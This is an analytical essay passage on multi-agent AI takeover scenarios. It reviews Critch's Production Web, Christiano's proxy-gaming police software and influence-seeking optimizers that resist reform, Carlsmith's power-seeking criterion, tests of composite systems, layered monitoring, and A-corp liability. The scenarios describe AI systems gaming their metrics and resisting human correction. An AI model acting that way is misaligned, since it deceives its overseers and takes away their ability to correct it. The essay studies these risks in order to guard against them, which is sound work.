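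### Processes that continue whoever takes part

A patchwork may turn out to be a planner, but Critch is more interested in outcomes that need no planner at the level of the whole. He calls them robust agent-agnostic processes, meaning processes among many agents that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Sometimes it is easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it.

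His main story, the "Production Web", begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers hand their jobs over to it, and companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies begin trading mostly with one another, in materials, construction and electricity. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators who look for harm to consumers can't build a case against them. By the time people understand that the companies are not preserving what humans need, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies go on producing until they have used up or destroyed things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

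Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. Humanity dies out in every version. He attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, a control loop that removes whatever is slow, including people, no matter who automates first. He advises against treating such processes as agents because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth.

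Critch doesn't claim that his account replaces the ordinary one, in which many agents each contributed to the disaster. He compares the two to chemistry and biology, which both describe the body. The two accounts suggest different remedies, either giving every AI system a strong aversion to harming humanity or reducing the competitive pressure, and Critch wants both. He also thinks some of these processes are good, perhaps including markets in which companies compete to regulate AI well.

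Critch wrote all the stories to end the same way, so they show at most that such an outcome is conceivable. Critics have also asked at what point a company whose AI does what its shareholders want would stop benefiting them. Shareholders also need drinking water, and a company could keep growing while spending something on keeping people alive.

To estimate how much such spending would hurt a company, suppose half of all companies, by size, reinvest everything they earn, while the other half reinvest 95 percent and spend the rest on people's needs, and both earn the same return. When the first half has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300-fold, and its share of the total has fallen only from 50 to 39 percent. But if consulting people about decisions makes the second half grow half as fast as the first, it will have grown only 100-fold, and its share will be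 about 1 percent.

Critch's story needs something closer to the second case. Its defenders can argue that keeping people involved hurts a company most by slowing it down. A board that meets its automated chief executive every week may cut the meetings to one a month, and then to one a year, because its rivals have done so. Each board may want them all to slow down, but none can do it alone without falling behind. Nobody has measured how large this disadvantage would be. If it is small, a modest tax or treaty could offset it.

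### Goals that are easy to measure

AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) also describes a disaster with no single culprit. In the first of its two scenarios, AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure. People can easily find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he should is harder, because no one can quickly measure whether the help has succeeded.

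Suppose a city buys software to run its police force and judges it by the number of complaints from the public. At first complaints fall because the software sends officers to the right places. Later it reduces them further by making the complaint form harder to find, or by limiting what people hear about burglaries. The city chooses a better measure, but the software then improves that measure too in ways that don't make people safer. Christiano expects something similar in companies and legislatures. He expects people to correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand and they have to supervise it with AI that is also optimized for something easy to measure.

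He writes that attempts at reform will then meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. This would create a collective system much more powerful than the people themselves. It could stop them from reversing the change, because almost everyone active in the world, counting the AI workers, would not want them to.

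The scenario is less clear about why the optimizers would resist. If the police software understands that a reform would lower its score and acts to prevent the reform, it is making strategically aware plans, and an examiner could in principle detect this by testing that system alone. If it doesn't understand this, the city can change the measure, and the software will pursue the new one. Resistance could still come from people, since a mayor who enjoys good figures may not want to know how the software gets them. Selection could also contribute to resistance if mayors keep software that makes them look good and replace software that doesn't.

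Christiano's second scenario depends on systems that seek influence. Such systems would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. He says the worry is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. Engineers who repeatedly adjust an automated company and keep whatever works could select for influence-seeking without intending to. Selection would then produce planners as well as substitute for them.

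### What resists correction when nobody plans to

Critch's and Christiano's scenarios both raise the difficulty Carlsmith illustrates with an electrical grid. A system that doesn't seek power won't resist engineers who try to correct it, so Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to fix the problem before it became existential. An account that leaves out planning therefore has to explain in some other way why nobody stops the disaster.

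The hole in the ozone layer is a useful case because no one wanted it. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because the gases were cheap and worked well, and a manufacturer that gave them up alone might have lost customers. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and later to phase them out. Some companies had lobbied against controls, and smugglers sold CFCs for years afterwards. But most of the industry moved to substitutes and did not look for another way to damage the ozone layer, as a planner with that goal would have.

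Governments have found it much harder to reduce the burning of coal and oil. No one planned climate change either, but whole economies depend on these fuels, and companies, workers and voters who stand to lose money organize against restrictions. So a process with no planner of its own can still resist correction, both because people depend on it and because planners inside it protect their own interests. This resistance is often strong but relatively open. Oil companies can lobby and mislead, but no one coordinates the whole fuel market to fake reform during an inspection.

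Carlsmith sketches a version of instrumental convergence that doesn't mention planning. Suppose a system has brought about a kind of outcome in many varied circumstances, and power would help it do so in a new one. If we expect its past behaviour to carry over, we should expect it to gain power there. He thinks the argument is stronger with planning, and markets illustrate why. The coffee trade has recovered from many frosts, but that is weak evidence that it would overcome government rationing, because recovering from a frost is quite different from overcoming a law.

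### Two tests on five systems

Critch's and Christiano's scenarios suggest testing whether a system as a whole gains power and whether it resists correction, regardless of what happens inside it. For some of the systems below, this test gives a different result from a test of one system's cognition.

| System | Does it meet the planning criterion? | Does the whole gain power? | Does it resist correction? |
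|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No, its model covers only the board | No | No |
| Company with human staff | Often, but Carlsmith sets it aside as human | Sometimes | Often, with lawyers and lobbyists |
| Market | No, it has no plan of its own | Its winners may | Sometimes, because people depend on it |
| AI organization | Perhaps, if the team as a whole understands and uses power | No sign so far | No sign so far |
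| Automated company | Probably | Probably, if it is profitable | Probably, by planning and because people depend on it |

The chess engine is an easy case because, although it plans better than any person within its game, winning at chess gives nobody control over anything else. The ordinary company fails Carlsmith's test only because it is made up of people, and that exemption weakens as AI agents replace the staff. The tests give conflicting results for markets, since no boundary an examiner could draw around a market would contain a plan for the whole market.

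The result for the AI organization depends on the team. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem outperformed the best mathematicians and must have planned a good deal, but nothing suggests that they considered how power would help them. Teams of AI consultants wrote less ethical proposals than single agents did. These teams sought no power and resisted nobody, so neither test would have caught them, but an organization can do harm just by carrying out a bad request well.

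The rival test is also too broad. A popular public health service may grow every year, and voters may punish any government that tries to cut it. The service gains power and resists correction, but mostly because people want it to. An examiner would have to ask whether the people who depend on a system would still defend it if they understood it well, which is harder than measuring its budget.

The rival test is also slow, because it can detect a gain in power only after it has happened. A planner's intentions can give earlier warning, so it makes sense to keep the planning criterion for AI teams and automated companies and apply it to the whole organization. The criterion doesn't suit markets, where regulators would do better to track who is gaining control and how hard those gains would be to reverse.

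### Examining the whole

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, points out that verifying that each agent is safe does not establish that the system they form is safe. It suggests monitoring for general ability, whether in one agent or spread over many.

To test the bakery chain's four planning programs as a whole, an examiner could run them together in a simulation of a year's flour trade. She could offer them chances to gain control that their instructions don't mention, and have the simulated owner change his mind halfway through to see whether they accept it. She should test the same versions and number of programs that the chain will use, since both can change how a group behaves, and test again when the chain replaces one of them.

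Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because no single measure is likely to be enough. In the first layer, agents would trade in a market that is cut off from the open internet and the real financial system, or connected to them only through controlled channels, and people would check the agents' actions before they affect the outside world. The other layers are the safety of individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. If each of the four layers misses a dangerous event one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. But if every layer relies on the same AI model to recognize danger, they may miss the same events, and the combined failure rate could be close to one in ten. Isolation also limits commercial use, since a company whose agents can't reach real customers earns nothing.

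Regulators have started to treat groups of agents as a separate subject. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) separates failures in how agents interact from failures in how people govern them. It also distinguishes a setting where the operating scope is locked down from one where general-purpose agents take part in governance with several centres of authority. The locked-down setting is easier to examine as a whole because its set of parts is fixed. Where agents from many companies come and go, an examiner may be unable to identify which agents belong to the system.

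### Holding AI-run companies liable

Courts face the same difficulty when something goes wrong. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Months later the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, others deny responsibility, and it is unclear whether one AI, a few or dozens were involved.

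Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a person who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as something that lasts and has coherent goals, so that a penalty can change its behaviour. They want thick identity because owners will not be able to watch everything their agents do. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives the example of a founder who has a team of AI agents do market research, build a prototype and write an investor pitch without supervision. One agent may copy data unlawfully and another may exaggerate the forecasts, and it can be hard to hold the founder responsible for either.

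Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. This would go beyond present corporate law. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human. An A-corp could act only through a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could delegate limited powers to other agents. Anyone harmed could trace the act to the A-corp and through it to the owner.

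Thick identity is supposed to develop from the A-corp's property. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to check on them. A-corps that do this badly will waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to have coherent goals, and to obey the law because fines would take away the resources they need to pursue those goals. They don't think voluntary adoption will be enough.

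The proposal gives courts and examiners a defined boundary around a composite system, with a name and a bank account, which they otherwise lack. But the fines may be too small to deter. Suppose an A-corp with $2 million can earn another $1 million by taking a shortcut that has a one in ten chance of causing $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so the shortcut is bad for society. But the A-corp can lose at most the $3 million it would then own, so its expected loss is $300,000 and the shortcut is profitable. Human owners protected by limited liability have the same incentive, and compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce it for both.

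The selection argument also has weaknesses. Ordinary companies have long faced competition, yet observers still judge many large ones to be rather incoherent. If A-corps did become more coherent, they would be closer to the systems Carlsmith fears, lasting planners that own property and understand well what power is for. Liability restrains such a planner only while the courts are stronger than it is. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because Bob can't get into his employer's bank account and would probably be punished if he stole. If Bob became much better at hacking or avoiding detection, the same contract would offer little protection.

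Liability also does little about Critch's Production Web. Its companies sell cheap goods and may break no law, so a court would have nothing to fine them for, even if it knew which company had done what.
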